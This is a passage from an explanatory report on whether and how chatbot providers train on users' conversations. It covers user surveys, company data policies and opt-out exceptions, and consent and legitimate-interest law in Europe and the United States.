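The awareness figure of 76% may also be too high, because the survey opened with a definition of model training. The researchers had added it after a pilot showed that some people didn't know what the term meant. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, got a much lower figure in summer 2024. They screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults and analyzed answers from the 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Only 36% knew that companies could train models on what they typed; 54% did not know, and 10% believed it did not happen.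 77% were unsure whether they could opt out. The two results are compatible, because people can have heard of training without knowing that it applies to their own chats, and awareness may have risen since 2024. Together they suggest that a large minority of regular users, perhaps a majority in 2024, did not know that their chats could be used for training.

### Bots in group chats

People can also end up in a conversation with a bot that someone else added. In *Bot Among Us*, Chou, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 374 people in October 2024 about bots in group chats on WhatsApp, Discord, Telegram and two smaller services. These bots moderate discussions, send reminders or run games. The researchers screened out anyone who took "chatbot" to mean something like ChatGPT, and they did not ask about training. The survey is relevant here because another person's choice exposes group members'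 information, as with Dana's brother.

Only 42% of users correctly identified which messages a bot on their service could read. Many of the others assumed the bot received only what it needed to do its job. People who felt well informed about this were no more accurate than the rest.

Chou and colleagues then told participants what the bots could access and asked again whether such access raised privacy concerns. The share who agreed rose from 64% to 73%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 27% to 38%. These figures exclude Discord users, because the researchers had described Discord's permissions misleadingly. The rise is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, because the study had no control group and participants who answer the same question again right after reading about permissions can guess what the researchers expect. Many participants were already concerned before the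 researchers explained what the bots could access.

When asked what bots should be allowed to read, 42% of respondents chose only the messages necessary for the bot's normal operation, 31% only messages that mention the bot, and 15% everything. The answers also varied with the bot's job. Most people wanted both a reminder bot and a moderation bot to read only relevant messages, but their second choice for the reminder bot was access only when tagged, while for the moderation bot it was access to everything. This looks like contextual integrity, with need as the transmission principle, and is further reason to doubt that users ignore purpose.

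### What people type

Surveys rely on self-reports, so chat logs are a useful check. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, taking one per IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. A commercial detector flagged personally identifiable information in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's curators had already removed some. That figure probably overstates how often people reveal who they are, because most of the flagged items were names of people or organizations, some of the names belonged to fictional characters, and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses.

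The detector also missed sensitive material that contained no identifier, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. To find more of it, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label conversations by topic. It labeled 6.3% as sexual content, 4.1% as health care, 3.3% as personal relationships and 2.0% as emotions and mental health. The researchers checked 20 positive labels for each topic by hand and found 87% correct on average, but this check doesn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

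These rates look low next to the vignette survey, in which 47% of participants had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental health support. They differ mostly because the rates are shares of conversations, while the survey reports shares of people. If someone asks about her health in one of her fifty chats, the survey counts her as having discussed it, but only 2% of her logged conversations are about health.

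Some users disclosed information about other people. One user, apparently a professor, asked for help with a recommendation letter and included the student's courses and a score of 76. Names appeared in 48% of translation requests, where people tend to paste in whatever they need translated.

WildChat's users are an unusual sample because they got free access without an account in return for letting researchers share their conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that some may have come to avoid being banned by OpenAI, which would inflate the amount of erotic and forbidden material. People with the most to hide may have stayed away because their chats would be shared. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a newer source, 300 ChatGPT users gave explicit consent and donated their exported conversations. They also filled in a survey, mainly about how and why they use chatbots. Researchers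 could use the same method to compare a person's privacy attitudes with what that person types and rates.

Most of the evidence for a gap between concern and disclosure compares different groups of people. In the vignette survey, however, the same participants expressed concern about ChatGPT and reported discussing health and money with it. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) examined the gap by pooling answers from 1,000 people in five studies, including the vignette and group-chat surveys, and having language models predict each person's answers about sharing data. Giving the models a person's stated privacy attitudes helped, but other information about the person was often more useful. The best model was right only 40.4% of the time, so this result may partly reflect how poorly the models predict.

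### Indifference, resignation or ignorance

Researchers call the gap between stated concern and disclosure the privacy paradox. For chatbots it is less of a paradox than it looks, because answering a message and training on it are different uses, and what people type to get an answer shows little about what they think of training. Whether they opt out is better evidence, and only 7% of participants in the British survey had done so. There are three common explanations for this low rate.

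The simplest explanation is indifference. Most of those British users weren't much concerned about training, and some people in both that survey and the group-chat one felt they had nothing to hide. That is reasonable for someone who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets. But indifference fits less well with the 82% who call chats sensitive, or with the low appropriateness ratings for sharing of any kind.

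Resignation could produce the same behavior. One British participant thought that avoiding chatbots was no protection, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Another participant, in the group-chat survey, described becoming numb to the use of personal data, since the alternative was to worry about everything they did online. Such a person might well tick "not concerned" on a questionnaire, so resignation can look like indifference in survey results. It is unclear how common resignation is. Malki and colleagues found cynicism or distrust in the comments of 14 of the 151 people who gave usable answers to the open questions.

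Ignorance has the most direct support as an explanation for why users don't opt out. Only 29% of the participants in Malki and colleagues' survey knew that they could, and someone who doesn't know about a setting can't express a preference by leaving it alone. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because most of those who did know had not opted out either. Some of them may have been indifferent and others resigned.

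Researchers could separate these explanations by describing training to users and seeing what they then choose. Few studies from 2026 ask about training specifically, and those that do are small or treat it as one control among several. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students used a simulated chatbot with a panel of privacy settings. Four opted out of training, three of them because it seemed an easy way to protect their information. Another kept sharing because they had already removed most of the sensitive details. A sixth intended to opt out but changed their mind after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's own. Information can therefore make people more or less willing to share, and who writes it may matter a good deal. In a similar student study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing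 Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), only two participants mentioned opting out of training when asked beforehand how they protected themselves.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compares how different privacy controls affect people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional conversations. A training opt-out did much worse than controls for deleting chats, cutting the odds of greater willingness by about 69%. Only 14% of those who saw this option had used it in earlier emotional conversations. Some did not know whether training would affect only their own copy of the chatbot or the model that everyone uses, and one felt too uninformed about training to decide. Others felt betrayed, perhaps because the setting was how they learned that the company trains on such conversations.

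## What company policies allow

Most users leave the training setting as they find it, so a company's terms largely determine what happens to their chats. Finding those terms takes some effort. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate policies. Companies also put important details on help pages, some of which have no fixed date. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, for example, shows how long ago it was last updated but not the date.

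### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The table gives the main consumer terms as of December 2026 and the date of each entry's source. OpenAI's terms come from its help pages and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). Anthropic's come from its announcement *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), its change log *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), and help pages such as *How long do you store my data?*. The defaults for Claude and Gemini, as of February, come from *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026). The other Google entries come from Google's October notice.

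| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training default | On (March 2026) | On (February 2026) | On (February 2026) |
| Opt-out | A setting or the privacy portal; covers new chats (March 2026) | A privacy setting; covers old and new chats (undated) | Turning off "Keep activity"; covers future chats (October 2026) |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; de-identified training copies can stay longer (August 2026) | Up to 30 days after deletion; with training on, up to five years in de-identified form (undated) | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read (October 2026) |
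| Human review | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and, without an opt-out, training (undated) | A small number of training staff, after removal of the user ID (undated) | A subset of chats, for improvement and for safety (October 2026) |
| Thumbs up or down | Allows training on the chat, whatever the setting (August 2026) | Stores the whole chat for up to five years and allows training on it (undated) | With Keep activity off, allows training on up to 24 hours of chats (October 2026) |
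| Temporary chats | No training (March 2026); deletion within 30 days (August 2026) | No training to improve Claude (undated) | No training; deletion after 72 hours (October 2026) |
| Advertising | Ads on the Free and Go plans, with personalization from past chats where that is on (August 2026) | No ads (July 2026) | No use of chats to show ads (October 2026) |
| Business accounts | No training by default (March 2026) | Outside the consumer training terms (August 2025) | Separate terms may apply to work and school accounts (October 2026) |

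OpenAI lets ChatGPT users turn off training and keep their chat history. In Google's Gemini, the Keep activity setting controls both training and chat history, so users who opt out of training lose each chat after 72 hours.

The opt-outs also differ in whether they cover past chats. If Dana opts out a month after asking about lithium, Anthropic would leave that chat out of future training. OpenAI and Google promise this only for chats after the opt-out, so she would also have to delete the old one. That might be too late, because OpenAI can keep a copy that it has already de-identified and separated from her account, and Google keeps chats that reviewers have read even if the user deletes them.

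None of the three companies uses temporary chats for ordinary training, but these chats are not fully private. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and a personalized temporary chat can draw on the user's stored memories. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and the ordinary training setting applies. Google still uses temporary chats to protect its services and the public, with some help from human reviewers.

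### Defaults at the other companies

King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to related documents. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect what a new user would see. They then sorted each company's disclosures into categories by hand. Most of the categories came from the principles behind California's consumer privacy law, and some came from European law. They added others for practices specific to language models, such as the use of training data.

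All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chat data indefinitely. Most let users opt out, but others did not. The data could include uploaded files and sensitive health information. Google and Meta also disclosed that they might use customers' data from their other services to train models or personalize chats. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, which raises further questions about consent.

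The count of six includes Anthropic, which did not announce training on ordinary consumer chats until August 2025, three months after the date of the policies studied. The count therefore describes the industry better after Anthropic's change than before it. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the study is evidence of their 2025 terms, which any of them may have revised since.

In February 2026, Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, made a similar comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. He read policies and help pages and captured the warnings and settings users see on screen. All five services trained on consumer chats by default, reserved the right to have people read those chats, and promised in some form not to sell user data. Only Gemini warned users in the interface against typing anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

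He concluded that the problem was "structural opacity" and did not find widespread abuse. But neither study audited the companies' systems, so a company could be doing more or less with chats than its terms allow.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

The best-known exception is feedback, which can override an opt-out at OpenAI. Google's exception can cover more than the conversation the user is rating. Suppose Dana has turned off the Keep activity setting, asks Gemini about lithium in the morning, and presses thumbs down on some broken Python code in the evening. Google may then collect the last 24 hours of her chats as context, including the one about lithium and any files she shared, and use them to improve its models. Specially trained teams review this data, and Google can keep it for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

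Anthropic's exception for feedback is narrower. The company stores the entire related conversation, but removes the user ID and does not combine the feedback with the person's other chats. It may train on the result "as permitted under applicable laws", with no exemption for people who have turned training off.

The companies have a fair reason to collect the conversation, because developers can learn very little from a thumbs-down alone. But that reason doesn't justify training on it. Staff could use the chat to find the fault and then discard it, or ask separately for permission to train. Christakis objects that a single click can silently override an account-wide choice, and he recommends that companies make the opt-out "feedback-proof". The exception for feedback matters more than any other for preference training, because a rated answer already comes with a label.

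Safety review is the second exception. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company can keep the chat for up to two years and its safety score for up to seven. Anthropic says in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it may use flagged chats to improve its internal safety models or advance its safety research. These models mostly detect misuse. However, an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also listed "internal generative models" among those the company trained on flagged material, so the line between enforcing the usage policy and developing the product has not always been clear.

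OpenAI has a more specific exception for Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive work. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may use content to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says it needs this exception to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The user's setting still applies outside those sessions.

Google's policy is less clear. Google says it won't use a person's future chats to improve its AI models if Keep activity is off and the person submits no feedback. But it still uses those chats for protection, and its explanation for European and British users lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example. A safety classifier is usually a trained model. Google also says that Gemini's settings don't control the processing of chats into anonymized data to improve its services,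 which leaves unclear whether some of that data is used in training.

Users can also miss a setting. OpenAI has separate controls for ChatGPT conversations, sharing voice data, and Codex, its coding agent. The Codex control determines whether OpenAI can train on additional context from the user's working environment. Neither the ChatGPT setting nor an opt-out through the privacy portal changes it, so a programmer who has used both may still be sharing code for training.

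### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic once had the opposite default, under which it would not train on consumers' conversations unless its systems flagged them, the user reported them through feedback, or the user explicitly opted in. It told users it would delete their prompts and the model's outputs from its back end within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and violations of its rules.

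On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train new models on consumer chats and coding sessions if users allowed it. New users would choose at signup. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that existing users got a pop-up with a toggle labeled "You can help improve Claude", which they had to turn off to refuse. Anthropic first set a deadline of September 28, then moved it to October 8. After that date, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats.

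The choice also affected how long Anthropic kept the data. It still kept data for 30 days if people refused, but for five years if they accepted. It kept feedback for five years regardless of the choice. An older Anthropic help page, *How long do you store personal data?*, gave ten years for feedback.

Anthropic said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also expected future models to improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention would support both model development and safety work. *Anthropic users face a new choice* called the change "a massive update" and reported that the company referred reporters to its blog post when they asked what had prompted the move. The article offered its own theories about the motive.

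Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice" to share their data. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is more exact, because users could already opt in under the old policy and the new one turned sharing on by default. In the company's favor, it asked every existing user and required an answer, rather than just quietly editing its privacy policy. Whether silence or a quick click amounts to consent is a legal question.

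Christakis objects that a user who agrees to help improve the model also accepts much longer storage. He thinks retention shouldn't depend on the training choice at all. Some connection is hard to avoid, because a company can't train on a chat it has already deleted, but that doesn't show why the period should be five years or why one toggle should control both training and retention. Users can reduce the problem somewhat by deleting a chat, which keeps it out of future training even within the five years.

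### Advertising inside the chat

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. Christakis found that ad personalization was on by default. If the user also had memory on, the system used past chats and stored memories to select ads.

In Europe, OpenAI asks for consent before it personalizes ads. People who refuse can choose between generic ads and a free version without ads that has additional limits. The generic ads still depend on the current chat, the user's location and the time of day.

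OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, who receive aggregate reports such as the number of views or clicks. But advertisers may tell OpenAI what a person has bought. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the US policy of April 30 was the first to state this explicitly. The May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also says that the company shares limited information with marketing partners to promote its own products elsewhere. A newer version took effect on September 10, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026) still lists both personalized ads and sharing with marketing partners.

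This is milder than selling a guess about Dana's diagnosis, because her conversation stays with OpenAI, but it still puts the conversation to a new use. The recipient and the type of information might look unchanged under Nissenbaum's original five parameters, so such ads strengthen the case for adding use as a sixth.

### The same question on a work account

Business customers get better terms on training. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which other companies use to build on its models, but organizations can choose to share data. Anthropic excluded its work, government, education and API services from the 2025 change. It normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*

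If Dana's hospital gives her a ChatGPT for Healthcare account, her questions about patients are excluded from training by default, but the questions about her own illness that she types at home on a personal account are not. If she asked about lithium on her work account instead, she could expose her illness to her employer, the party she most wants to keep from knowing. OpenAI says the administrators of a business account may be able to access its content.

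Business terms also have exceptions. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations that had arranged for it to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Under the rule, which concerns safety monitoring, no employee can read the conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Eligible customers can also get access logs.

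### Email, files and other connected accounts

Chatbots increasingly work with material the user never typed. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through accounts the user connects, and ordinary chatbots can connect to accounts too. One request can draw on years of email, much of it from people who have never used the service.

Google says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that connecting apps to Gemini is off by default. If a user connects Gmail, Drive or Photos and leaves the Keep activity setting on, Google may use what Gemini takes from those apps to train its models. In an undated help page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, Google says it trains generative models on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini produces from the inbox or photo library to answer requests, not directly on the inbox or library itself. If an email is short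 or especially relevant, the summary may be the full email.

Suppose Dana's brother sends her two lines about his lithium dose, and she later asks Gemini what he wrote. Gemini retrieves the message, which is short enough to enter the record whole. Dana chose to mention her brother to a chatbot in the earlier example, but here she only has to ask a question for his own words to be included. No setting of his own will keep them out of training.

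Google says it reduces personal information in such interactions or applies techniques "like differential privacy" before training, except when it needs to address abuse or harm. It doesn't say when it uses each approach. It also doesn't give a privacy budget, which measures the strength of a differential privacy guarantee, so users can't tell how much protection they get.

Human reviewers normally see the summaries and excerpts. If the user submits feedback, which also overrides a training opt-out, reviewers may look at some of the Gmail inbox or photo library itself. Disconnecting an app does not remove what Gemini has already saved from it. The user has to delete the Gemini activity to do that, and this comes too late for anything a reviewer has seen. Google advises people not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training, which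 would rule out most inboxes.

Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless someone copies it directly into the conversation. This rule is better for Dana's brother than Google's, since his email would stay out as long as nobody copied it in. But Anthropic also says that it may use the entire conversation, and it's unclear whether a passage that Claude quotes in an answer counts as copied. Anthropic may also train on data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser.

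OpenAI includes data from connected services in its definition of user content, and it may train on user content unless the user opts out. The policy therefore covers an email fetched by the chatbot in much the same way as a typed message.

Agents also collect information as they work. Google says this includes call and message logs, screen content and, for tasks in a remote browser, screen captures and cookies that hold the user's login information. Users may therefore not know everything the company holds, even if they remember everything they typed. Google also warns that Gemini may mistakenly make purchases or share data with third parties.

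### How the policies have changed

Privacy policies change, so anyone who reads them has to keep rereading them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 privacy policy versions and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries. OpenAI alone published 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months.

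A program paired each changed sentence with the most similar sentence in the next version. If the two were similar enough, it counted the change as a modification, and otherwise as a deletion or an addition. Two of the researchers then sorted the 3,463 edits by topic, agreeing on 92.8% before discussing the rest.

Most edits to the policies added text. The policies were about 54% longer than a baseline for ordinary software, required a college reading level and contained a lot of vague wording. Length varied considerably by company, with Mistral's versions averaging 2,462 words and xAI's averaging 5,646. Providers also reused one another's clauses with small changes, and some replaced the names of specific laws with broader phrases.

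The edits clustered in passages about what companies collect directly from users and in those for particular regions or audiences. Tao and colleagues compared the dates of the edits with a timeline of events and found that companies often updated policies alongside product launches. Changes in response to regulators tended to come later. Matching dates can't prove what caused an edit, and the version history leaves out Google's and Meta's main policies because those cover each company's whole business. Still, the pattern suggests that companies often revise their policies to fit new product features, for example by adding a paragraph about email when a chatbot gains the ability to read it.

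### The case for these terms, and Sealed Mode

OpenAI argues that training on chats makes its models more accurate, capable and safe, and better at solving each user's problems. Google says such training improves accuracy and safety. The experiments on user feedback give these claims some support, but most of the gains were modest, and the approval signals used at Meta and OpenAI also did harm.

These reasons explain why a company would train on chats, but not why it would do so by default. A company could reply that too few people would volunteer and that those who did would be unusual. The finding that feedback from many people works better than the same amount from a few gives that reply some weight. But if the reply is correct, the company is relying on people who would not have agreed if asked. King and colleagues question whose interests the data collection serves and point out how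 powerfully defaults facilitate it.

Christakis accepts that providers need a viable business and some safety monitoring. Most of his ten recommendations would leave training in place but make it easier to see and refuse. He recommends that companies offer separate controls for safety, analytics and training, and let people keep their full history with training off. He also wants companies to say which vendors can read chats in plain text. Where feasible, they would also notify users when a chat goes to human review or give them a log of the kinds of access. Anthropic already offers eligible business customers something like this log.

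Christakis's most ambitious proposal is Sealed Mode, a clearly labeled option for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would show no ads in a sealed chat, would not train on it, and would keep it only for a strictly limited period. It would also minimize human review and keep any personalization separate from the rest of the account. Encryption and related techniques would enforce part of this, so users would depend less on the company's promises. He leaves the exact design open and says his recommendations still need testing.

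Temporary chats already provide some of this, mainly the exclusion from training. They do less to limit insiders' access, and they don't let people keep the conversation, which someone managing an illness may want to do. Sealed Mode would serve Dana better if she noticed it before typing. If her chat began with Python and drifted to her diagnosis, it would start without Sealed Mode on.

The proposal would also disadvantage other patients, because developers could not use feedback from sealed chats to train models to answer health questions accurately. They would have to get feedback from paid clinicians or from patients who agreed to donate their conversations.

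## Consent, objection and deletion

Patients who donate a conversation agree to a particular use of it. It is much less clear what a user agrees to by leaving a training setting on. European law sometimes lets a company train on chats without consent, provided people can object. Under American law, the main question is whether the company kept its promises. In both places, withdrawing a conversation is harder than sharing it.

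### What valid consent requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of what a person wants, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act. California's privacy law uses almost the same words. The person must also be capable of deciding and able to withdraw consent later.

An opt-out default already fails the requirement that consent be given by an affirmative act. In a 2019 case about the lottery website Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent to cookies. Dana, who has never seen the training switch, has done even less than a user who leaves such a box ticked. People who clicked through Anthropic's 2025 pop-up did act, but the switch was already on, much like the ticked box.

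Many users also lack the information they would need, as the British surveys showed. Christakis cites a study by Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of chatbots' privacy risks. Reading the privacy policy doesn't necessarily help. King and colleagues found that Amazon's main privacy policy did not mention AI training, although a notice inside its Nova chatbot did.

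A choice is free only if refusing carries no unrelated penalty. Gemini users who refuse training lose their chat history, which looks like such a penalty. In Europe, consent is also suspect if a company makes it a condition of service without needing the data to provide the service. The better terms for business customers, which King and colleagues call a two-tiered system, show that a chatbot can work without training on its users' chats.

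Consent must also be for a specific purpose. Dana might let the company use her chat to make answers about lithium more accurate, but not to make the chatbot more likable. A single switch for improving the model covers both uses, along with products the company hasn't thought of yet.

Capacity to consent gets little attention except where children are involved. The law presumes that adults can decide for themselves, but some people open a chatbot during a depressive episode, when they are in no state to weigh a data policy. Asking for consent at signup avoids this problem, but at that point users may not know that they will later have a diagnosis to confide.

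The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A settings switch meets that standard for future chats, but it does not change a model that has already learned from past ones.

### How much the default decides

The number of people who agree depends heavily on the default. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people who took an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more of them. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, while 96% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to avoid it. The wording changed along with the default, so inertia may not explain the whole difference.

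The design of a consent prompt also affects whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested cookie banners on 40 people and found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a chatbot's training setting. The best available figure is the 7% of British users who told Malki and colleagues they had opted out, but it can't show what the same people would have done under the opposite default.

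It doesn't follow that most of them would refuse if asked. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online a hypothetical question about organ donation. Under an opt-in default 42% agreed to donate, and under an opt-out default 82% did. When people had to choose with neither answer preselected, 79% agreed, so the opt-out default came closer to what they wanted. Chat training could turn out the same way, since few British users worried about it, or the opposite way, since American users rated even well-protected sharing as inappropriate. A company could find out by asking new users a plain question with neither answer preselected, which would also give it better consent than either default.

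### Consent and legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is only one of six. Chatbot companies often rely on another, legitimate interest, under which they can train on Dana's chat until she objects, rather than having to wait for her to say yes. An opt-out default can therefore be lawful in Europe even though it isn't consent.

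Legitimate interest comes with a three-step test:

1. The company must pursue an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so no less intrusive method would do the job.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The Irish regulator had asked for guidance during its dispute with Meta, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Board accepted that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but held that disclosing a practice in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean people can reasonably expect it. Companies can strengthen their case with safeguards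 beyond what the law requires, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts and a delay between collecting the data and using it.

In Dana's case the first step is easy, at least if the company says "more accurate health answers" instead of "better services". The second is harder because the company would have to show that paying clinicians to write and compare answers, or asking for volunteers, is not good enough. The experiments on user feedback only partly support that. At the third step, her illness and her likely ignorance of the practice count against the company, while thorough de-identification and an easy opt-out count in its favor.

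The Board also said that if a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase the data or, in some cases, the model itself. If the model is anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its use. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. The Board wants regulators to assess this case by case, so a company can't simply assert that its weights contain no personal data.

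Dana's chat raises a further obstacle because it concerns her health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the obvious exception, and legitimate interest is not one. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. Chat logs that mix coding questions with diagnoses fit that description fairly well. The Board has not resolved this part of the question, which is the hardest, because Opinion 28/2024 left sensitive data aside.

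### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle some of this through legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, included a new Article 88c that would name AI development as a possible legitimate interest. The member states opposed Article 88c in April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But they had accepted a version of it, Article 88 bis, by the time the Council, which represents them, agreed on a position on October 21.

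The article is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October.

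Supporters and critics disagree about how much the article would change. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, welcomes it because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) accepts that legitimate interest can work if companies apply the three steps properly, but fears that regulators and courts would read the article as a presumption that training is lawful. *AI* (2026), from the privacy group noyb, goes further, arguing that any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful and calling the result "digital expropriation".

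If Cornelißen (2026) is right in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing step remains, that reading of the text goes too far. EDRi's worry is more plausible. A company that can point to an article naming its activity will find the balancing step easier to pass.

The two versions also differ on the right to object. The Commission's draft called for an unconditional right, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The Council's version instead refers to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR. Under Article 21, people must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. The switches in ChatGPT and Claude are already less restrictive, since users don't have to give a reason.

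The Council would allow sensitive data in training sets only as incidental remnants. A company that found health data, for example, would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This rule suits text scraped from the web better than chat logs, because a company that invites questions about health can hardly call the health data users give it incidental.

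Under another clause, if a third party received Dana's record without direct identifiers and couldn't work out who she was, the record would not count as personal data for that party. Whether they could identify her would depend largely on how much "nurse", "small town" and "lithium" narrow the search.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The strongest state law, California's, allows companies to collect personal data but gives residents six rights: to know what a company has collected, to correct it, to delete it, to opt out of its sale or sharing, to limit the use of sensitive information, and to get equal treatment when they exercise the other five.

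None of these is a right to refuse training. A company that trains its own model on Dana's chat hasn't sold the chat, and "sharing" in this law refers to a kind of targeted advertising. The right to limit the use of sensitive information doesn't cover information that a company processes without aiming to infer characteristics about the person, and a developer could argue that it wants to learn about good answers, not about Dana. The state's regulations may offer her more, because they require companies to get consent for uses that consumers wouldn't reasonably expect. Surveys of what chatbot users expect could therefore become legal evidence.

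The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, is the main regulator of changes to privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, which had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms could be unfair or deceptive. The FTC objects to companies applying new terms to old data without clear notice and agreement. Anthropic mostly avoided this in 2025 by applying its new terms only to new or resumed chats, although resuming an old chat could bring in messages the user typed under the earlier promise.

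The FTC can also order a company to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it. King and colleagues count three companies that have received such orders. As of 2025, the FTC had taken no such action against a large chatbot developer.

### The Italian case and other enforcement

Europe's most prominent case ended without a ruling on whether the training was lawful. Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, after a breach that let some users see the titles of other people's chats. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding, among other things, that the company had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before starting, had not informed people properly and had no system for checking users' ages.

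On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that February, but the court held that it should have sent the file to Ireland.

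In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that it can. They point out in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court never explained how Ireland could gain authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, no regulator can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT, and other foreign companies could escape pending cases by opening a European office in time. As of June, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

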